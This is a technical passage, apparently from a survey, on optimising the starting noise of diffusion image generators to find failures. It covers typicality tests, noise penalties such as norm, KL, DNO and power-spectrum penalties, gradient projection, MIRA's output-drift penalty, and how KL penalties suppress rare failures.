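Shuffling the entries of z before testing them can also hide unlikely patterns. Tang and colleagues and Hwang and colleagues both test randomly shuffled copies of z, since the order of independent draws shouldn't matter. But shuffling scatters a wave, which makes it as hard to detect as the random-sign pattern. In the extreme case, sorting all 16,384 entries from smallest to largest would create a smooth ramp that a sampler would practically never produce, and shuffling would turn that ramp back into ordinary-looking noise.

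Such patterns affect real generators. When Hwang and colleagues gave FLUX the prompt "A car" with noise whose entries had the right distribution but the wrong spectrum, the picture was visibly worse. An evaluator should therefore also test z in its original order.

A reassuring result can be misleading for the same reason. Tang and colleagues' measure of plausibility fell much more slowly when they optimised scores trained on human preferences than when they optimised brightness. The noise may have stayed closer to typical, or it may have moved in directions that the measure doesn't detect. The measure alone can't distinguish these two explanations.

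### Why no list of tests is complete

*The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* (2025) gives the alternating sequence 101010… as an example that passes the usual typicality test for a fair coin, although nobody would believe a fair coin produced it. Because no single test is enough, *Lossy Compression, Realism, and Coordination* (2026) suggests combining many, such as the frequency of ones and the frequency of the block 01. A rich enough family of tests may be sufficient. However, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that no method can guarantee better-than-chance performance without some assumption about which alternatives matter.

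Theis describes an ideal version of the combined test, which he calls a universal critic:

U(x) = −log P(x) − K(x).

Here P is the distribution that x supposedly came from, and K(x) is the length of the shortest computer program that prints x. The critic's value is high when x has a much shorter description than a genuine draw from P would have. The alternating noise gets a high value because a one-line program prints it. Nobody can compute K exactly, so practical tests can only approximate the critic.

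Theis proves that the universal critic does at least as well as any computable likelihood-ratio test, minus the number of bits needed to describe the test's alternative distribution. For the shift of 20, the alternative is a Gaussian centred on 20u, which gives the shifted noise a log-likelihood about 289 bits higher than the standard Gaussian does. If u is an arbitrary list of 16,384 numbers, describing it takes far more than 289 bits, so the theorem no longer guarantees that even the ideal critic would detect the shift.

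But an evaluator who has the generator and the scorer can describe u briefly, as the direction in which the score increases. The evaluator can therefore take the direction of travel from one run and measure how far the final z of a second, independent run extends along it. For ordinary noise, this measurement follows a standard Gaussian, so a value of 20 would reveal the overshoot. The check works perfectly in the flat example, where every run moves in the same direction. Runs on a real generator may move in different directions, in which case the check would miss more overshoots.

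### Likelihood as a test of the output

The evaluator could judge the image instead of the noise. Some generative models can compute a density for any image, including normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that turn images into Gaussian noise and back. The evaluator could train such a model on real photographs and reject findings to which it gives a low likelihood.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that a model can give a higher likelihood to images unlike its training data than to images like it. They trained Glow, a flow model, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 bits. Photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset averaged 2.39, although the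 model was not trained on any. Each image has 3,072 numbers, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image. Two other kinds of model did the same, and a Glow trained on pictures of clothing gave a higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to clothing.

The same group proposed an explanation and a remedy in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019). Samples from the CIFAR-10 model never look like house numbers, so they conjectured that house numbers are like the all-zero vector, dense but outside the typical set. Their typicality test therefore rejects likelihoods that are too high as well as too low:

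1. Average −log p over the training images to estimate the model's entropy H, the value that a typical image should have.
2. Average −log p over a batch of M test images and take the distance from H.
3. Repeat step 2 on many batches of M genuine images, resampled from a held-out set, and note the distance that 99% of them stay within.
4. Reject the test batch if its distance is greater.

For Gaussian noise, −log p is half the squared norm plus a constant, so this becomes the norm test, with all its blind spots.

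With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test rejected every batch of ten house-number images but only 42% of batches of two, while wrongly rejecting about 1% of genuine batches. The need for batches makes the test awkward for failure search, which produces findings one at a time, and a batch of findings may mix real failures with artefacts. Larger batches don't always help. For one model trained on clothing, the test rejected only 1% of batches of 25 pictures of letters, whose likelihoods had almost exactly the same range as those of clothing.

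Later papers give different causes. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to errors in the models' density estimates, not to typicality. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that flows learn correlations between nearby pixels, which are much the same in any picture, rather than what the picture shows. But Wang and colleagues got the same failure from a plain Gaussian fitted to the pixels, without a deep network. When they paired a random house number with a random CIFAR-10 photograph, the Gaussian's likelihood identified the house number as the outlier only 2% of the time (guessing would give 50%). A correlation test built from the same Gaussian was right 95% of the time. So the Gaussian contained enough information to tell the two apart, but likelihood was a poor way to extract it.

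Theis points to a partial fix, which is to subtract the image's size as a compressed PNG, a rough stand-in for K(x), from −log p. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a correction of this kind raised a deep model's success at detecting house numbers from 16% to 86%. With TinyImageNet as the training set, the corrected score still did worse than guessing at detecting CIFAR-10 images (39%).

Diffusion models have the same weakness. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) built a sampler that steers toward high-likelihood images. It produced blank images, cartoon-like drawings or blurry photographs, depending on how much noise remained when the steering began, even though the training data contained no cartoons. Ordinary samplers never returned images with such high likelihoods. Blurring an image also raised its likelihood, and on a set of face photographs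 the model's likelihood estimates were 97% correlated with the amount of information in the image. An evaluator who filtered findings by likelihood would therefore tend to keep images with little detail, such as plain walls, and discard detailed ones, such as crowded streets.

### Density depends on the coordinates

Even a perfect density model wouldn't settle the matter, as Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. If an invertible function f rewrites x in new coordinates, the density becomes

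p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|,

where the determinant measures how much f stretches the space around x. Stretching a region spreads its probability more thinly and lowers the density there, though nothing about x has changed.

When Gaussian noise vectors are described by their D entries, the all-zero vector has the highest density. Le Lan and Dinh instead describe each vector by its length r and its angles. The density then includes the factor r^(D−1), which is zero at the origin, so the all-zero vector has the lowest density.

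Typicality tests can fail too, because their results depend on the coordinates used for z. If we replace each entry of z with its percentile, 0 becomes 0.5 and 1.64 becomes about 0.95. The percentiles contain the same information, but they are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the density is 1 everywhere. Every vector, including the all-zero one, then has the typical density, so the test accepts them all. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) describes a similar case, in which a change of variables removes all low-density regions from the background data, so a search for unusual events in such regions finds nothing.

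Le Lan and Dinh also show that a suitable change of coordinates can give each point any desired density. They conclude that density-based methods rely on unstated assumptions about which coordinates are right. For images, the choice is not obvious, because pixel values, a compressed file and a network's internal features can all describe the same picture.

The probability that the noise falls in a given region doesn't depend on the coordinates used to describe it. For example, if z is standard Gaussian noise and u is a fixed unit vector, u·z exceeds 4.75 in about one draw in a million. In a sound test, the evaluator therefore chooses a property of the noise in advance, such as its norm, its mean or the strength of one frequency, and calculates how often an ordinary draw would be at least as extreme as the one being tested.

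## Penalties that keep the noise typical

An evaluator who tests only the final noise vector wastes the whole run when the vector fails. A penalty acts earlier, by making the search give up some failure score whenever z stops looking like a Gaussian draw. The search then climbs

s(G(z, c)) − γR(z),

where R(z) is the penalty and the weight γ sets how strongly it counts. Each choice of R measures certain properties of z and leaves the search free to change the rest. The shift of 20u, added to an ordinary draw of 16,384 numbers, again helps to show what each one misses.

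### Limiting the distance

The simplest safeguard is to limit the size and number of steps, which requires no statistics. If each step moves z by at most a, then K steps move it by at most Ka. Eyring and colleagues rely partly on this limit by clipping the length of the gradient and stopping after 50 steps. 99% of ordinary draws lie within about 7.1 of a one-in-a-million failure region, so 20 steps of at most 0.36 each would be enough to reach the region from there if the search went straight to it.

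A distance limit treats all directions alike, so it stops a long shift with random signs, which none of the statistical penalties below can detect. But it still allows some very rare vectors. Moving a typical draw 7 units along u puts it where random sampling lands about once in 10^12 draws, and moving it 7 units directly away from the origin makes its length ten standard deviations above average.

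The limit also rules out a lot of harmless movement around the shell. A soft penalty on distance from the starting draw, as in the 2018 work on unrestricted adversarial examples, lets the search go further when doing so raises the score enough.

### Fixing the length

To keep z on the Gaussian shell, the evaluator can rescale it after every step:

z ← √D · z / ‖z‖.

This projection needs no penalty weight and takes almost no time, but it barely reduces a shift in a fixed direction. Adding 20u to an ordinary draw, where u is a unit vector, increases its length from 128 to about 129.6, and rescaling it to 128 leaves 19.8 of the 20 units.

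The norm penalty is a softer version of the same idea. The length of a Gaussian vector follows a chi distribution, and the penalty is the negative log of its density, without the constant:

R(z) = ‖z‖²/2 − (D − 1) log ‖z‖.

The penalty is smallest on the shell and, close to it, grows as the square of the excess length. The shift of 20u makes the vector 1.56 units too long, so the penalty is only about 2.4. A penalty that matched the true improbability of the shift would be about 200.

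Eyring and colleagues use the norm penalty with a weight of 1, together with four scorers that predict human preferences. In one demonstration they replaced the scorers with a function that rewards a single colour, such as red or blue. The search first recoloured the car and then began to recolour the background, but did not end in a solid block of colour. They credit this to the noise staying in distribution and the generator being well trained.

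They also found that the optimised images were more varied than ordinary ones, and they suggest that this is because the search "adds structure to the noise" and moves it away from a mean of zero. If so, the search has produced the kind of noise that a norm penalty cannot exclude. This may not matter to someone who wants better pictures, but it is a problem for an evaluator who wants to know what users will see.

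### Mean, variance and kurtosis

The next penalties look at the entries of z as a collection of numbers. One compares their mean μ and variance σ² with the Gaussian values of 0 and 1, using a formula for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are:

R(z) = ½(μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1).

This penalty responds to an equal shift on every entry, which the norm penalty largely misses. Its value is about 0.012 for the shift of 20u. Multiplying by the 16,384 entries gives 200, which is the right order of magnitude for how improbable the shift is. Summing the penalty over entries instead of averaging it therefore makes it 16,384 times stronger.

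Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails are, and a Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3. The penalty is

R(z) = ( (1/D) Σ ((zᵢ − μ)/σ)⁴ − 3 )².

The kurtosis penalty uses fourth powers, so a few extreme entries change it sharply. Putting the whole shift of 20 on one entry raises the kurtosis from 3 to about 12, while the kurtosis of ordinary draws varies by only about 0.04. But the formula first subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so doubling every entry leaves the penalty unchanged.

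Hwang and colleagues treat all of these penalties as ways of matching moments, which are averages of powers of z's entries. The norm penalty matches the second moment, the KL penalty the first two, and the kurtosis penalty the fourth. Moments don't depend on the order of the entries, so sorting z leaves every one of these penalties unchanged, and matching more moments would not fix this problem.

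### DNO's probability penalty

Tang and colleagues turn their test of the noise's mean and covariance into a penalty in four steps:

1. Split the n numbers in z into m subvectors z₁, …, z_m of length k, so that n = mk.
2. Measure how far the subvectors' mean is from zero and their covariance from the identity matrix I:

M₁ = ‖(1/m) Σ zᵢ‖ and M₂ = ‖(1/m) Σ zᵢzᵢᵀ − I‖.

3. Bound the probability that Gaussian noise would deviate at least this far:

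p₁ = min{ 2 exp(−mM₁²/(2k)), 1 },

p₂ = min{ 2 exp(−(m/2) · max{√(1 + M₂) − 1 − √(k/m), 0}²), 1 }.

4. Shuffle the entries of z at random, repeat steps 1 to 3 for each shuffle, and average log p₁ + log p₂.

The search adds γ times this average to the score. (The published formulas have "max" in place of the outer "min", which must be a misprint, because it would make every bound at least 1.) To judge a finished vector, Tang and colleagues instead use P(z), the smallest bound over all the shuffles. They use the average for the penalty because it changes more smoothly as z moves.

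They recommend k = 2 and 100 shuffles. With k = 1 the penalty ignores relations between entries, and with k = 100 there are too few subvectors for the bounds to be precise. In their test of darkness, k = 1 and k = 100 both did worse than k = 2 or k = 10. The number of shuffles made little difference once it was large enough.

The penalty has no effect wherever the bound equals 1, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. For the starting noise of Stable Diffusion 1.5, with k = 2, the covariance part stays at zero until M₂ passes 0.058. To push M₂ past that value on its own, the correlation within pairs has to be more than five standard deviations from zero. A slow wave of length 20 gives an M₂ of about 0.05, so it would usually go unpenalised even without shuffling the entries.

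When the search covers the noise at every denoising step, a penalty computed over all the steps together can miss a large shift in one of them, so an evaluator should compute it separately for each step's noise. Suppose the search shifts the starting noise by 20 units, spread equally over its entries, and leaves the other 49 sets of noise unchanged. The bound p₁ is below 10^−43 when computed on the starting noise alone, but about 0.27 when computed over all 820,000 numbers, because the unchanged numbers dilute the shift.

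### The black duck, with and without the penalty

To test the penalty, Tang and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 1.5 for a black animal while rewarding brightness, or for a white animal while rewarding darkness. Because the reward conflicts with the prompt, off-distribution artefacts are likely, and they are easy to spot from the animal's colour. They ran each search from 1,000 random seeds with γ = 1 and used two other models to rate how well each picture matched its prompt.

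The penalty made the score rise slightly more slowly, but pictures matched their prompts better on both ratings throughout the run. P(z) rose and fell with those ratings. It was also near zero for the all-zero vector, which gave a picture with nothing recognisable in it.

Comparing runs after the same number of steps can make a penalty look more effective than it is, because a slower search has had less time to go wrong. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports this effect in fine-tuning, which changes the generator's weights rather than its noise. A KL penalty that kept the model close to the original slowed the rise in the score, but pictures from penalised and unpenalised runs had similar faults when the runs reached similar scores.

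Tang and colleagues partly answer this concern by showing pairs of pictures that are almost equally bright or dark. With the penalty, the animal was more likely to keep its colour for the prompts "black rabbit" and "white chicken". But these are selected examples, and the averages over 1,000 seeds are plotted against steps rather than brightness.

With the penalty on, the search also produced pictures with purely black or purely bright backgrounds. Tang and colleagues call this remarkable because prompting alone does not make the base model produce such backgrounds, and other developers had needed fine-tuning. The result is a warning for evaluators, because either ordinary sampling produces these backgrounds very rarely, or the search has left the typical set in a way that the penalty does not measure.

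The penalty had less effect on scores trained on human preferences, for which Tang and colleagues reduced γ to 0.1. When they optimised the aesthetic score, the penalty did not noticeably change the speed of the search, but it stopped two other preference scores from falling. They think the aesthetic score itself discourages off-distribution pictures, because such pictures tend to be ugly. A failure score will often reward ugliness, so an evaluator should expect results closer to those of the brightness test and start with a larger weight.

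### Penalising the power spectrum

Hwang and colleagues look for patterns with a Fourier transform, which rewrites z as a sum of waves. Let a_k be the magnitude of the wave at frequency k, divided by √D. For ordinary noise, nearly every a_k has the density 2a e^(−a²), with a mean of 0.886 and a standard deviation of 0.46.

It would be natural to penalise each frequency by the negative log of this density. But the search could then minimise the penalty by setting every a_k to the most likely value, 0.707. The resulting spectrum would be far too even, for the same reason that maximising the Gaussian density leads to the all-zero vector. Hwang and colleagues avoid this by dividing the frequencies into random batches of 16 and penalising only the batch averages:

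R_power = average over batches of | (mean of a_k in the batch) − 0.875 |.

Individual frequencies can still vary within a batch. The full penalty gives R_power a weight of 25 and adds two moment terms, |mean of z| and |√(mean of zᵢ²) − 1|. Like DNO's penalty, it is computed on randomly shuffled copies of z.

Hwang and colleagues tested whether each penalty could repair bad noise. They started from a checkerboard pattern in FLUX's noise, with the prompt "A guitar", and minimised each penalty on its own. After 10,000 steps, the norm, KL and kurtosis penalties left strong traces of the checkerboard. DNO's penalty did better, but some structure remained and the picture had unnatural textures. The new penalty left noise with no visible pattern and gave a clean picture of a guitar, in about a fiftieth of the time DNO's penalty took.

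The first three penalties were bound to do poorly because each changes an entry by an amount that depends only on the entry's value and on averages over the whole vector. Entries that start equal therefore stay equal, so a checkerboard with two values would always keep its pattern.

It is less obvious why the new penalty succeeds, since shuffling scatters a checkerboard too. It probably succeeds because it has no flat region, which would let it remove patterns without detecting them. Every new shuffle produces batch averages that miss 0.875 by chance, and the penalty pushes the entries to correct them. Over thousands of shuffles, these pushes act like added random noise while the moment terms hold the length steady, so the pattern fades.

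Hwang and colleagues then used the penalties in real searches, raising FLUX's aesthetic score on prompts for pictures of animals. They checked the results with ImageReward, a scorer that the search did not optimise.

| Penalty | Aesthetic score, 200 steps | ImageReward, 200 steps | Aesthetic score, 500 steps | ImageReward, 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 5.99 | 0.83 | 5.99 | 0.83 |
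| Search without a penalty | 7.02 | 0.41 | 8.11 | 0.35 |
| Mean and variance (KL) | 6.78 | 0.53 | 8.14 | 0.42 |
| Kurtosis | 6.97 | 0.74 | 8.05 | 0.80 |
| Norm, as in ReNO | 7.06 | 0.75 | 8.15 | 0.77 |
| DNO's penalty | 6.90 | 0.77 | 8.08 | 0.64 |
| Moments and power spectrum | 7.14 | 0.75 | 8.44 | 0.84 |

The penalties do more than slow the search down. At an aesthetic score of about 7, ImageReward had halved without a penalty but had fallen by only about a tenth with the norm penalty. Stopping the unpenalized search early would not have helped much, because ImageReward had already dropped to 0.40 after 100 steps, when the aesthetic score had risen by only 0.4.

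The ranking of the penalties is harder to explain. The KL penalty covers everything the norm penalty does and the mean as well, yet it did much worse. DNO's penalty was behind both the norm and kurtosis penalties after 500 steps, although it is the only one of the three that accounts for relations between entries. The paper says the new penalty beat ReNO's and DNO's at every checkpoint, but its full results show both of those penalties slightly ahead on ImageReward after 200 steps. The new penalty did lead on both scores in the table after 500 steps.

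When the search optimised PickScore, which rates a picture's quality and its match to the prompt, it did little damage even without a penalty. Over 500 steps, ImageReward rose from 0.48 to 0.52 without a penalty and to 0.59 with the new one.

Hwang and colleagues warn that a low value of their penalty does not guarantee Gaussian noise. A very low value is evidence against it, because a vector with a penalty near zero has a more even spectrum than almost any random draw. For genuine FLUX noise, the batch averages miss their target by about 0.09 on average, which makes the full penalty about 2.3. An evaluator should therefore keep the penalty in its ordinary range rather than minimize it.

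### Projecting the gradient

A large enough gain in score can outweigh any of these penalties. Hwang and Sung (2026), in *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation*, replace the penalty with a projection. They divide a vector's frequencies, in their natural order, into blocks of 16, and define the vector as noise-like if, in every block, the sum of the magnitudes and the sum of their squares exactly equal the values expected for Gaussian noise. At each step they replace the score's gradient with the nearest noise-like vector, then pass that vector to the Adam optimiser.

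The projection changes the strength of each wave but not its phase, so the new direction still points uphill. No small group of frequencies can dominate the step, which makes it hard for the search to build up a visible pattern. The projection has no weight to choose and takes 0.04% of the running time.

Checking the noise in its natural order helps detect patterns that shuffling hides. Tang and colleagues made a vector with such a pattern by repeating a quarter-length piece of noise four times, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced a poor image from it. This repetition leaves three quarters of the frequencies at exactly zero, so the vector breaks the rule in every block.

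In tests on FLUX, Hwang and Sung raised the aesthetic score from 5.99 to 8.91 in 200 steps, while the norm penalty, DNO's penalty and the 2025 spectral penalty reached between 7.02 and 7.13. They chose the runs so that PickScore, which the search did not optimise, stayed at about its original level. Their method matched the others' 200-step scores in 60 steps, which took 70 seconds instead of 232 to 255. The fiftyfold saving in the checkerboard test matters little in practice. A full run with DNO's penalty took only about 8% longer than one with the spectral penalty, because generating the pictures takes most of the time.

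Hwang and Sung wanted better pictures at a higher score, but getting them does not show that the noise is reachable. A direction with random signs already has an even spectrum, so the projection hardly changes it and the search can move far along it. At their learning rate of 0.02, the first Adam step alone moves FLUX's noise vector of 65,536 numbers a distance of about 5 units.

The experiments also projected the noise vector itself at every step. Genuine noise lies close to the set in angle, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.988 in a million draws. But for vectors of FLUX's length, that allows a distance of up to about 40 units, enough to enter or leave a failure region. Projection may therefore remove a failure or create one, so an evaluator who projects a vector must generate and score the picture again.

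### Choosing the weight

The right value of γ depends on the units of the score and on how R is written. Tang and colleagues advise tuning it for each score and prompt on a few samples and a few steps. If a vector is δ units too long, the norm penalty pulls it back with a force of 2γδ, so its length settles where this force equals g, the outward part of the score's gradient. Keeping δ within one standard deviation, 0.7, therefore requires a γ of roughly g/1.4 or more.

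Hwang and colleagues avoid the problem of units by rescaling the penalty's gradient to match the size of the score's gradient at every step. But the penalty then pulls just as hard when z is already typical as when it is far from typical.

When γ is too small, the score rises quickly, but R leaves the range of ordinary draws and the pictures stop matching the prompt. When γ is too large, the picture hardly changes from its starting point, and most runs run out of steps before reaching the threshold t. An evaluator could mistake this for a sign that the generator rarely fails. To check, the evaluator can run the search on a failure that random sampling has already found at a known rate and see whether the search still finds it.

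An evaluator can set the penalty weight by computing R for a thousand ordinary draws, trying several weights on a small batch of runs, and keeping the smallest weight at which R for the final vectors stays within the range of those draws. The weights should be compared at equal failure scores. The evaluator also needs at least one noise test that the penalty does not include, because a search that has optimised a statistic will usually pass a test based on it. After a search with a shuffled penalty, for example, the evaluator can check the spectrum in the original order and the distance travelled along the direction that an independent run took.

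Even a well-chosen penalty weight controls only the noise. Zhai and colleagues argue that this cannot be enough, because tiny changes in the noise can produce very different images.

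## Constraining the output as well as the noise

Zhai and colleagues give examples in which a generator produces markedly different images from the same prompt and almost the same starting noise. Their method, MIRA, therefore constrains the image itself by penalizing drift from the image that the search started with.

At some points in noise space, a tiny change in the noise changes a generator's output a lot. If a generator draws either a sitting cat or a running cat and nothing in between, a small step across the boundary between them swaps one picture for the other. *Instability in Diffusion ODEs* (2025) calls a map unstable at z if ‖Ju‖ > ‖u‖ for some direction u, where J is the Jacobian. A small step along u then changes the output by more than the size of the step. *CCS* (2025) shows that with DDIM, a widely used sampler, a slight change in the starting noise changes the image roughly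 in proportion. The two results are compatible because the constant of proportionality can be large.

Zhai and colleagues state their claim formally in terms of the KL divergence, whose general form is

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = E[ log( P(x) / Q(x) ) ], with x drawn from P.

The divergence is zero when P and Q are the same distribution and grows as P puts more of its draws where Q rarely does. Their proof uses a toy model of denoising that multiplies a number by θ at each step and adds fresh noise of variance σ². When θ is above 1 and there are many steps, two starting values z₁ and z₂ lead to output distributions with a divergence of about

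(θ² − 1)(z₁ − z₂)² / (2σ²).

Since θ can be arbitrarily large, no single bound covers every network. But each θ has its own bound, which can be small. With θ = 1.1, σ = 1 and 50 steps, moving z by 0.1 moves the average output by 11.7. The added noise gives the outputs a standard deviation of 256, so the divergence is only 0.001.

### How MIRA penalises drift

With a failure score in place of the original reward, MIRA's loss is

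−s(x, c) + β D_KL( p(x | z, c) ‖ p(x | z₀, c) ),

where z₀ is the starting noise, z is the current noise and β is the penalty weight. Nobody can compute this divergence for real images, so Zhai and colleagues derive a stand-in:

1. The divergence between the final images is at most the divergence between the whole denoising trajectories.
2. Each denoising step draws x_t from a Gaussian with mean μ_t and variance σ_t², so the log-probability of the step is −‖x_t − μ_t‖²/(2σ_t²) plus a constant.
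3. The gradient of that log-probability is h_t = −(x_t − μ_t)/σ_t². Papers on diffusion call such a gradient the score function, which has nothing to do with the failure score.
4. Adding up the steps gives S(z) = Σ σ_t²‖h_t‖², and the penalty is β(S(z₀) − S(z)).

The algorithm generates an image from z₀ and stores S(z₀). In each of the next 50 rounds, it generates an image from the current z, computes s and S(z), and moves z down the gradient of −s + β(S(z₀) − S(z)). With 100 denoising steps per image, a run takes about five minutes on one A100 graphics processor.

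A variant called MIRA-DPO uses only comparisons of which of two images scores higher, so it would suit human raters who can say which picture is worse but not by how much. Zhai and colleagues tested it on JPEG file size with the prompt "generate an image of a blue pig". DNO shrank the file by making the picture nearly blank, while MIRA-DPO's picture still showed the pig.

The stand-in is a poor match for the divergence. S(z₀) is a constant, so it drops out of the gradient, and the search maximizes s + βS(z). Only its starting point ties the search to the starting image. The stand-in can also be negative, unlike a KL divergence. Zhai and colleagues saw small negative values and attributed them to sampling variance, but the loss also falls whenever the search raises S(z) above S(z₀).

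Step 3 raises another doubt because, by its formula, σ_t²‖h_t‖² is the squared length of the standard Gaussian noise added at step t, so S(z) measures the noise, not the image. Programs usually take the score function from the network's noise prediction instead, in which case S(z) measures how much noise the network predicts over all the steps. Rewarding predicted noise may well discourage blank pictures, but the derivation doesn't show that it does. Zhai and colleagues leave the tightness of the stand-in to future work.

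The trajectory divergence in step 1 also has a simple exact form if z is only the starting noise. Each noisy image in the sampler depends only on the one before, so trajectories from z and z₀ follow the same rule after the first step. The later terms cancel, leaving ‖μ(z) − μ(z₀)‖²/(2σ²), where μ and σ belong to the first step. This compares two noise vectors after one round of denoising, so it is much closer to a penalty on the noise than on the image. In the experiments, z includes the noise at every step, so each z gives exactly one image, and the divergence between two different images is infinite.

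### What the experiments found

The method could still work for reasons not covered by the derivation. Zhai and colleagues measured drift by comparing each method's images with 900 ordinary images from Stable Diffusion 1.5. They used CMMD, a distance between two sets of images based on a neural network's features. The distance was 0.063 for MIRA and 0.281 for DNO.

One hundred volunteers also chose which of two pictures they would rather receive for a given prompt. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the aesthetic score, they preferred MIRA to DNO 80.3% of the time. With SDXL, a larger model, they preferred MIRA only 55.75% of the time. The SDXL test used a different score, HPSv2, which is trained on human preferences, so the smaller advantage could come from the generator or from the score.

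The average scores help to explain these results:

| Method, on Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Minutes per image | Aesthetic score | Brightness | Darkness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 0.04 | 5.37 | −0.12 | 0.09 |
| Best of 50 | 1.6 | 6.11 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| DNO | 5 | 9.04 | 0.95 | 1.04 |
| MIRA | 5 | 5.65 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

MIRA raised the aesthetic score by only 0.28 in five minutes, while picking the best of 50 random images raised it by 0.74 in a third of the time. A search that raises the score so little will naturally stay close to ordinary images, and Zhai and colleagues did not compare MIRA with DNO at equal scores.

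The brightness and darkness tests give better evidence for the method. MIRA achieved about 85% of DNO's gain on both. GPT-4o, a vision-language model used as a judge, chose MIRA's pictures of single animals in 78% of comparisons for brightness and 64% for darkness. However, the judge's instructions favored softer lighting and images that were not completely white or black, which counts against the pictures DNO tends to make in these tests.

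Zhai and colleagues also compared MIRA with methods that run several denoising trajectories and keep or resample the promising ones. Each comparison used 45 prompts and gave both methods equal time. Against one of these methods, DAS, MIRA won on 38% of prompts for the aesthetic score, 78% for darkness and 80% for brightness. Against best-of-50, it won on 53% for the aesthetic score, which is close to a tie with so few prompts.

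### Ordinary noise gives ordinary output

For an evaluator testing the generator itself, a distorted cat is a realistic failure if the noise that produced it is a typical sample, even if it barely resembles the good cat the search started from.

Drift from the starting image matters to a service that wants to improve a user's picture while keeping what the user asked for. It has little bearing on whether a failure can occur, because two random draws for the same prompt can easily be as different as a brown cat on a sofa and a black cat in a garden.

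A theorem called the data-processing inequality makes this precise. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Hypernetworks*, apply it to a generator G with fixed weights. If q is any distribution of noise vectors, p is the standard Gaussian, and G(q) and G(p) are the distributions of the resulting outputs, then

D_KL( G(q) ‖ G(p) ) ≤ D_KL( q ‖ p ).

If a collection of noise vectors is close to Gaussian in distribution, the images generated from it are at least as close in distribution to the model's ordinary output. This doesn't contradict Zhai and colleagues, who compare the outputs of two individual noise vectors. The comparison between collections is the relevant one for an evaluator.

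*Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (Shin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses a related identity. Multiplying the Gaussian density of each noise vector by exp(s/β) makes high-scoring noise more common. Passing this reweighted noise through a deterministic generator gives exactly the same distribution as multiplying the probability of each output by exp(s/β). The reweighted noise and output distributions are the best ones under a KL penalty on the noise and on the output respectively, so in the ideal case an output penalty gives no further benefit.

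The ideal case requires the right distribution of noise, which no penalty in the previous section guarantees. The random-sign shift passes all the statistical tests, so a search can satisfy them with noise that no longer follows the distribution the theorem assumes. Zhai and colleagues' criticism of existing noise penalties therefore has some merit, but the penalties fail because they miss some patterns, not because the generator magnifies small changes.

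One way to control the distribution is to train a second network that corrects each random draw z. In *Noise Hypernetworks*, this network adds a correction f(z), and the divergence of the corrected draws from the Gaussian is roughly half the average of ‖f(z)‖². This approximation requires f to vary slowly. When z contains 16,384 numbers, the error bound is about 0.8 if f changes by at most 1% of any change in z, but 88 if the limit is 10%.

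*Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (Kim, Kim and Ye, 2026) avoids this approximation by adding fresh noise of size σ to each correction and then restoring the vector's original length. The divergence is then at most the average squared length of the correction (measured before the noise is added) divided by 2σ².

An evaluator who trained such a network on a failure score could use it to put a lower bound on how often ordinary sampling fails, as well as to find failures. If every corrected draw failed and the divergence were at most 13.8, the data-processing inequality would imply that ordinary sampling fails at a rate of at least e^(−13.8), or about one in a million draws.

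### The penalty also suppresses failures

The same calculation shows that an output penalty also penalizes genuine rare failures. Suppose a failure has a true rate of one in a million, and an evaluator collects only examples of it, distributed as they would be under ordinary sampling. Each failing output is a million times more common in this collection than in ordinary output, so the collection's KL divergence from ordinary output is ln(1,000,000), or 13.8. No collection made up entirely of such failures can have a smaller divergence. If only half the images are failures, the divergence is still at least 6.2.

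A search with near-zero drift has therefore found almost no rare failures. For the same reason, a large CMMD does not show that the findings are unrealistic. We cannot tell from CMMD whether DNO's figure of 0.281 comes from noise that no sampler would supply or from images that are reachable but rare.

A formula in He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, shows how strongly the penalty acts. Under the best distribution for a KL penalty of weight β, the relative probability of two outputs x₁ and x₂ is

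p*(x₁)/p*(x₂) = [ p(x₁)/p(x₂) ] · exp( (s(x₁) − s(x₂))/β ),

where p is the generator's ordinary output distribution. Suppose every failure scores 1 and every other output scores 0, and failures have a rate of one in a million. With β = 0.2, only about one output in 6,700 is a failure. With β = 0.1 it is one in 46, and with β = 0.05 nearly every output fails. An evaluator would need to know roughly how rare the failure is in order to choose β, but that is usually what the evaluator is trying to find out.

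In a small demonstration of the problem in GARDO, He et al. trained a model on clusters of points. They placed one of the high-scoring clusters where the original model rarely put points. A standard method with a large KL penalty did not raise the score. With a small penalty, the model's outputs collapsed into too few clusters.

A penalty on unusual images works directly against the search, because the failures being sought are unusual too. Tests of the noise avoid most of this conflict, because the noise that produces a one-in-a-million failure is statistically ordinary by those tests.

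### Whether a KL penalty prevents exploitation

Most of the evidence on whether KL penalties stop a model from exploiting its scorer comes from fine-tuning. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) proves that, without any constraint, the distribution with the highest expected score puts all its probability on the single best-scoring image. A better scorer would change which image that is but would not prevent the collapse onto one image.

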